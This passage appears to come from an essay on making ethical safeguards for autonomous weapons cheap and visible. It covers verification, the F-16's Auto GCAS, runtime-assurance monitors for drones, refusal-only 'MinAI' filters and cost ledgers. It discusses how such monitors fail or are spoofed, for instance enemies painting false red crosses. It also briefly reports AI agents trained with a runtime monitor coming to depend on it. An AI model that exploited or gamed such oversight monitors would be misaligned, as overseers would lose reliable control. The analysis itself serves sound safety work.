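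The two positions are compatible if the administration accepts human involvement but not a treaty that defines it. But "involve" is a weak word that leaves as much open as the "appropriate" human judgment in Directive 3000.09. The understanding could still help if it makes each side think the other is less likely to abandon human control, since in a trust dilemma a small shift in that estimate can change a side's decision.

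*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides do better by honouring the pact than by breaking it, so it needs no outside enforcer. It is hard to imagine the United States giving China military technology on these terms, but methods for testing AI or preventing accidental launches might be easier to share.

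### Checking a limit that exists in software

Any agreement on human control is difficult to verify. A satellite can photograph missile silos, but a drone that waits for approval can look identical to one that doesn't. An army could show inspectors the restricted version and install different software after they leave. Full access to the code might let inspectors verify the restriction, but a rival would also learn from it how to jam or deceive the weapon.

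Slow detection can be enough to undermine a promise to keep a constraint. Suppose two armies repeatedly play the game with *g* at 5 and *h* at 3, and value each round's result at 90 percent of the previous round's. An army that secretly drops the constraint gains 2 a round until its rival notices and drops it too, after which both lose 3 a round for good. Cheating leaves the army better off only if the rival takes nine or more rounds to notice.

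In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check compliance without exposing the software. Each state would record what the operator saw and ordered during every engagement, and deposit a digital fingerprint of the record. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the record's contents, but it would no longer match if anyone altered them. After a suspicious strike, inspectors could ask for the original record and check it against the fingerprint. The method can't expose an attack that a state never recorded, and a state that has broken the rules can refuse to hand anything over, although refusing would look bad.

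Once a war has begun, wreckage provides a cruder check. Investigators can identify the processor and cameras in a downed drone and sometimes recover its software. If the drone has no radio receiver or cable, nobody could have approved its attack after launch, so either a person chose the target beforehand or the drone's software selected it.

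## How can safeguards be built so that their costs are low and visible?

Even when an army can't check what its rivals do, its engineers can reduce how much performance a weapon loses to a safeguard, and its testers can measure the remaining loss. The best-documented example is a safety system in the F-16 fighter jet, which pilots resisted for years. Like a software veto, it overrides a trained operator in the middle of a mission, but it isn't an ethical constraint, because it protects the pilot and doesn't stop any use of force on moral grounds.

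### How the F-16 avoids the ground

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Air Force Magazine attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. In May 2016 a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a turn of more than 8 g. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how the jet fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took control, rolled the jet upright and put it into a climb.

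Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, explain the method, which the software repeats throughout the flight:

1. It uses satellite and inertial navigation to place the jet on a stored map of terrain heights.
2. It scans a fan-shaped area ahead, which bends into any turn, and builds a side view of the highest ground there.
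3. It predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g.
4. If that escape path touches the ground in the side view, the software flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

The software tests the escape path rather than the current path, which keeps it from interfering too often. Every bombing dive points at the ground, so a test of the current path would interrupt dives that the pilot intended to pull out of.

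Older warning systems often used height, which is a poor guide to danger. At 3,000 feet, a jet descending at 50 feet per second has a minute before impact, while one diving at 800 feet per second has less than four seconds.

To find out how late the recovery software should act, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports that pilots considered a recovery premature if it began more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the jet could still escape. But a pilot needs at least two seconds to react properly to a warning, so any warning early enough to work would come too early for pilots to tolerate.

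This may be why six earlier warning systems on the F-16 failed. Pilots ignored them or switched them off, and the accident rate per flight hour didn't change. Auto GCAS removes human reaction time by flying the recovery itself, and its designers set it to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds to spare. In this case, the design that gave the machine more authority interfered least with the mission.

The designers also required the system to do no harm, avoid interfering with the mission, and prevent collisions, in that order of priority. If a recovery might endanger the jet or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission, the software stays inactive. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that preventing collisions ranks last because pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering, which leaves them unprotected.

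### Thirty years from first tests to the fleet

Engineers began work on Auto GCAS in 1984, and the Air Force started installing it in September 2014. Perceived penalties account for some of the delay. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* slides (2021) describe "fierce resistance from the pilot community". In a profile by Service to America Medals, an awards programme for federal employees, former assistant secretary of the Air Force Sue Payton recalled that pilots didn't want to give up control and feared false alarms.

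A lack of money and poor data also delayed the system. Funding ran out in 1996, and the engineers continued the work with help from Sweden. They demonstrated the system on a standard F-16 in 1998, but installing it across the fleet would have required new hardware that was too expensive at the time. The Air Force upgraded many of its F-16s between 2000 and 2005, after which those jets needed only new software.

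In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed an accident study that had counted crashes without dividing them by flying hours. With the hours, he could show that most deaths in fighter aircraft came from pilots who reacted too late or had lost consciousness. That year the defense secretary told the services to halve their accidents. A later analysis found that the fighter force could reach that goal only with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS).

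Mapes also calculated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft. That ratio is too high for the F-16 alone and may include later fighters, for which the forecast savings were much larger. The Air Force expected to save $530 million on its F-16s, which at 65 to 1 would imply a total cost of about $8 million, but Israel is about to spend tens of millions of dollars to equip its own fleet.

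Pilots' attitudes mattered more once the system was in the cockpit, because they can turn it off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015). The pilots' trust depended most on the absence of false alarms. They also trusted the system more because it flew a manoeuvre they would have flown themselves, and because two arrows on the display move toward each other as a recovery approaches. For *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* (2017), Richardson surveyed 142 operational F-16 pilots soon after the system arrived. The results supported a model in which pilots' use of the system depends on how useful and easy to use they believe it is.

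*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that operational pilots generally welcomed the system and trusted it about as much as it deserved. Payton thought the system had changed many minds by saving its first life soon after it was installed. These studies fit the hypothesis that people accept a safeguard once they learn that its performance penalty is low. They don't prove it, because pilots learned about the low penalty and the saved lives at about the same time.

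Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says the system has saved 12 jets and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 jets and 12 pilots. Neither page has a date, so the lower count may be older. The FAA VAIL Project reports that no F-16 with the system had the kind of crash it is meant to prevent in more than eight years. The designers expected it to prevent 98 percent of such crashes. The record is consistent with that but is weak evidence for it, because a system that worked only 90 percent of the time would still have a 28 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

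Air forces now ask for Auto GCAS. In about 2015 it was planned for the F-35 around 2024, but it reached that jet in 2019. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's defence ministry wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask for faster delivery, according to *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on December 2 that Israel will soon install it too.

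### What an ethical constraint can't copy

One pilot saved by Auto GCAS wrote to thank the engineers, but a family spared by a software veto will probably never know about it, and the crew may still believe that the target was lawful. An army that wants evidence of the benefit of such vetoes therefore has to collect it deliberately.

The ranking of requirements also needs to change. An air force may rank completing a mission above preventing every crash, because the risk falls mainly on its own people, but it can't rank the mission above the ban on attacking civilians.

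Auto GCAS and an ethical constraint also respond to doubt in opposite ways. When Auto GCAS has unreliable data, it does not intervene. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so a weapon with unreliable data should usually hold its fire. Greater doubt therefore means forgoing more lawful targets, which makes good sensors more valuable to an ethical constraint than to a collision avoidance system.

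### Runtime assurance

Engineers use a similar design, called runtime assurance, for machines whose main software is too complicated to verify. A simple, verified monitor takes over from the main software only when the machine is about to break a safety limit. For example, if a drone must stay inside an area its commander has marked, the monitor would take over when the drone was about to leave it.

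1. The complex software, perhaps a neural network, proposes the next movement.
2. The monitor calculates where the drone would be after that movement.
3. It checks whether a simple backup controller could still stop the drone inside the area.
4. If so, the drone makes the movement. If not, the backup controller brakes or turns the drone, and returns control once there is room to manoeuvre.

Testers have to verify only the monitor and the backup, so the supplier can retrain the neural network without invalidating that verification. This could shorten the retesting delays that Wood and Hamilton describe.

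The penalty depends mainly on how early the monitor acts. Suppose the drone flies at 30 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It would need 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 metres to stop. Checking ten times a second adds 3 metres, and allowing for a position error of up to 10 metres brings the total to 103 metres.

In a square five kilometres wide, a 103-metre margin on every side leaves the drone 92 percent of the area. A more cautious fixed margin of 500 metres would leave it only 64 percent. Both designs keep the drone inside the square, but the second excludes more than four times as much ground.

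Published tests suggest that the penalty can be modest. In 2019 Ankush Desai and colleagues described SOTER, a runtime assurance system for drones. In one test, a fast but unverified controller finished a short course in about 10 seconds but broke the safety limit. A safe controller took 24 seconds, and SOTER, which combined the two, took 14. The safeguard added about four seconds, compared with about 14 for the safe controller alone.

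In 104 hours of simulated flight, SOTER's safe controllers took over from the fast ones 109 times, about once an hour, and the fast ones flew the drone more than 96 percent of the time. The mathematical proof of safety assumed that the safe controllers would always run promptly, but the computer's ordinary operating system sometimes delayed them, and the drone crashed 34 times as a result.

A count of takeovers doesn't show how many were needless, but a tester could find out by rerunning each simulated flight from the moment of the takeover with the monitor switched off. A takeover was needless if the drone stays within the limit in the rerun. For Auto GCAS, the engineers measured pilots' tolerance before designing the system to stay within it. They recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, which puts the failure rate below about 0.2 percent in the conditions they tested, with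 95 percent confidence.

Runtime assurance works for numerical limits, such as limits on area, time, height or number of shots. It can't determine whether a man with raised hands is surrendering or waving to a friend, because no simple, verified monitor can tell the difference.

### Doing the work before launch

Many constraints can take less time to apply at the moment of firing if people do more of the work beforehand. A computer can check preset limits on area, time and target type almost instantly. These limits still carry a performance penalty, because they exclude some lawful targets.

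An army can reduce that penalty by requiring an operator's approval only for targets outside preset limits. Suppose 100 lawful targets appear in an evening, exposed for one minute on average, and the limits cover 60 of them. If approval takes ten seconds, the army would lose about 15 targets by requiring it for all 100, but about six by requiring it only for the other 40. This works only if the drone still has a link to an operator for those 40 and the commander chose the limits carefully.

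A list of protected sites could work in a similar way. If each entry on the no-strike list included the site's outline, its type of protection, the date of the last check and the evidence for it, a weapon's computer could compare the aim point with the list in a fraction of a second. It could also send any target with old evidence to a person. That rule might have caught the outdated entry for the school in Minab before the attack.

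The work shifts to the people who maintain the list. If a command has 10,000 entries and spends 15 minutes a year checking each one, it needs 2,500 hours, or between one and two full-time staff. That is inexpensive, but a yearly check won't reveal that families moved into a school last night. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conroy (2024) told a Red Cross conference that better legal reviews of weapons would be easy to achieve, while a detailed, real-time picture of civilian life would be difficult and need serious investment. Conroy worried less about whether such tools are technically possible than about armed forces' lack of interest in paying for them.

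### A red cross that computers can read

Another way to keep data on protected sites up to date is to let the sites identify themselves. The International Committee of the Red Cross has been developing a digital emblem, an electronic counterpart to the red cross on a hospital roof. The project began with computers. A hospital's network would carry a signed message so that military hackers would know the law protects it.

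Felix Linker and David Basin of ETH Zurich published a technical design for a digital emblem in 2023. A hospital publishes the emblem together with signatures from authorities that vouch for it, such as a government. No army would use a check that warned the enemy, so the design lets an attacker check the signatures without revealing that it is planning an attack.

A similar signal could identify an ambulance or a field hospital to a drone. It would add little delay, and the attacker would not have to rely entirely on its own intelligence. But the emblem covers medical and humanitarian work, so it wouldn't have applied to an ordinary school like the one in Minab. Jamming could block a radio signal, and an army that wants to hit hospitals could use the emblem to find them.

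### An AI that only refuses

The "minimally just" AI, or MinAI, that Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed would use the same kind of information. It would look for a few clear reasons to stop an attack, such as a red cross on a vehicle or a person who is plainly surrendering. If it found none, the attack would go ahead under whatever other rules applied. The ethical governor, by contrast, was meant to approve each attack only if it passed every check.

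This makes the engineering easier. In the earlier example, the governor's four checks together permitted only 81 percent of lawful attacks, whereas a MinAI that wrongly detects a protected sign in 1 percent of lawful attacks would permit 99 percent. It could also keep working after launch, so that a missile steers into an empty field if its camera detects an ambulance.

In *Taming the Killer Robot*, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt want MinAI to inform the design of every autonomous weapon. They propose it, together with 11 ethical principles, as an alternative to a ban, which they think would discourage the research needed to make such weapons behave better. Supporters of a ban could accept MinAI for missiles that people aim and still reject weapons that choose their own targets. When the software flags nothing, it has only failed to recognise a protected sign, which is much weaker than evidence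 that the target is lawful.

### Legal advisers inside the supplier

Reviews can cause a different kind of delay by holding up a whole weapon for months. Wood and Hamilton propose that armed forces place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms. The advisers would give input when the company wanted it but could not block a design. The main American reviews use much of the same evidence about a weapon, so work done early could serve all of them.

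Suppose a firm releases a new version of its targeting software every month, and a mistake enters the training data in month 3. If the review starts in month 12, the mistake affects ten versions, and engineers may have to redo much of the work they have done since month 3. If an adviser notices the mistake in month 4, the engineers have two versions to repair.

Because advice is voluntary, a firm in a hurry can ignore it. Advisers who spend years with a design team may also come to see its problems as the team does. The armed forces could reduce that risk by rotating advisers and barring them from the final review of anything they helped design. Wood and Hamilton don't offer the scheme as a complete solution, and nobody appears to have measured how much time it would save.

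### A cost ledger for a software veto

Buyers can't compare safeguards fairly if they see only the performance penalties. A ledger would list what each safeguard takes away next to what it prevents. Suppose a force proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 50 would be wrongful, and a software filter blocks 2 percent of the lawful strikes and 80 percent of the wrongful ones. The ledger would list 19 lawful strikes blocked and 40 wrongful strikes prevented.

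| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful strikes carried out | 950 | 931 |
| Lawful strikes lost | 0 | 19 |
| Wrongful strikes carried out | 50 | 10 |
| Wrongful strikes stopped | 0 | 40 |

The force loses about one lawful strike for every two wrongful strikes it avoids. Other penalties should be counted too. If the filter takes a tenth of a second and targets stay exposed for an average of one minute, the force loses one or two more lawful targets. If the filter adds $200 to the price of each of 1,000 weapons, the force pays $5,000 for each wrongful strike it avoids.

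The result depends heavily on how many of the proposed strikes are wrongful. If that share is *p*, and the filter blocks a share *b* of the lawful strikes and a share *a* of the wrongful ones, the number of lawful strikes lost for each wrongful strike stopped is

*b*(1 − *p*) / (*a* × *p*)

With 50 wrongful strikes in 1,000, this is 0.475. With five, it rises to almost 5 for the same filter. A careful unit could therefore find the filter a nuisance even though a careless unit badly needs it.

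Human review can recover many of the lawful strikes that the safeguard blocks. Suppose a person reviews each blocked strike after two minutes, and targets stay exposed for an average of ten minutes. About 18 percent of the targets would be gone by then. If the reviewer approved every lawful strike that was still possible, the force would lose three or four lawful strikes instead of 19. If the reviewer also mistakenly approved one in ten of the wrongful strikes that were still possible, about three would go ahead. Whether that is acceptable is a moral and legal judgment, but the people responsible can at least see from the ledger what they are choosing.

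### Getting the numbers from tests

In combat, nobody knows for certain which strikes were lawful, so the figures for a ledger have to come mostly from tests. On a range or in a simulation, testers can decide in advance which targets are lawful, then run the same scenes with and without the filter.

The tests have to be fairly large. If a filter wrongly blocks no more than four of 500 lawful attacks, a buyer can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of wrongly blocking them is below 2 percent. But a filter with a true rate of 1 percent would fail that test by chance more than half the time. With 1,500 attacks and a limit of 20 wrongly blocked, the same filter would pass about nine times in ten. To show that it stops at least 80 percent of wrongful attacks, the filter would have to stop about 170 out of 200.

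A contract could make these numbers binding. For example, it could require the supplier to keep wrongly blocked attacks below 2 percent, stop at least 80 percent of wrongful attacks, and add no more than a tenth of a second of delay. The buyer needs both percentages because a filter that never blocks anything would meet the first requirement. The supplier should also have to repeat the tests after any update that could change the results.

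Test-range results may not hold in war, as the M85 bomblet's failures in Lebanon showed. An army could check a filter in the field by first running it alongside its existing human review, where it would only record what it would have blocked. Investigators could later examine the cases where it disagreed with the reviewers, and commanders would see the performance penalty before they had to accept it. But warnings about clearly protected sites, such as hospitals, ought to reach a person at once, because the army shouldn't ignore them for the sake of the trial.

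### Cheap safeguards may be weak

A safeguard can have a low penalty because it does very little. Suppose only ten of the 50 wrongful strikes involve a marked ambulance or another clear sign of protection. A MinAI that catches nine of them and wrongly blocks two lawful strikes has a better ratio of wrongful to lawful strikes blocked than the filter in the ledger. But it lets through 41 wrongful strikes, while the filter lets through ten. A buyer who looked only at the lawful strikes lost, or only at the ratio, would choose the weaker safeguard.

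People may also rely on a safeguard for more than it can do. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust Auto GCAS too much could fly more aggressively, believing it will always save them. The arrows that helped test pilots trust the system also show how close the aircraft is to the ground, and Ho and colleagues found that this cue could change how pilots fly. In a 2023 study by Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, some AI agents trained with a runtime monitor also came to depend on it.

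In the ledger, the filter stops 80 percent of wrongful strikes, so staff who trusted it would have to propose five times as many before the benefit disappeared. That seems unlikely. The MinAI stops only 18 percent, so an increase of about 22 percent would be enough to cancel its benefit.

### A visible cost is easier to attack

Publishing the penalty carries a political risk, because an official who wants to loosen the rules could quote the 19 lost strikes and leave out the 40. Commanders would also object to the lost strikes, since they can name the launcher that got away.

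Keeping quiet about a safeguard's performance penalty is probably riskier than disclosing it, because exaggerated beliefs like those about McChrystal's directive then go unchallenged. Auto GCAS gives some reason for optimism, since the programme was halted but revived after Mapes produced better figures. But his figures covered the Air Force's own pilots and aircraft. An army has less incentive to count harm to foreign civilians, so someone other than the weapon's buyer should do it. In the United States, the natural choice would be the Pentagon's independent test office, despite its staff cuts.

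Armies also shouldn't use a ledger to decide whether to obey the law. They may not attack a hospital that is still protected, however many lawful strikes they must forgo because of the rule. The ledger's figures are useful for choosing between two ways of following the same rule and for deciding how far to go beyond what the law requires.

### Enemies may exploit known limits

An enemy that learns a drone won't attack anything marked with a red cross can paint one on an ammunition truck. If it put false signs on 95 of the 950 lawful targets, the filter would block those 95 and about 17 of the rest, so the force would lose about 112 lawful strikes instead of 19. A test against an enemy who doesn't adapt would miss most of that penalty.

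Misusing the emblem in this way is illegal, but that won't stop everyone. Signatures would make a digital emblem harder to misuse, because the enemy would need an authority to vouch for the truck, and that authority could lose its credibility once the truck exploded. For painted signs, the force can have a person review suspicious cases. The reviewer needs time and a working communications link, so there is again a performance penalty, but only in those cases.

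An army can also publish its rules without publishing its settings. An enemy that knows a drone stays inside a marked area gains little if it doesn't know where the area is and the commander changes it for every mission. Commanders can't keep the list of hospitals secret in the same way, and enemies already hide near hospitals when people make all the decisions. A fair test of the software would therefore count a lost target only if a human crew could lawfully have attacked it.
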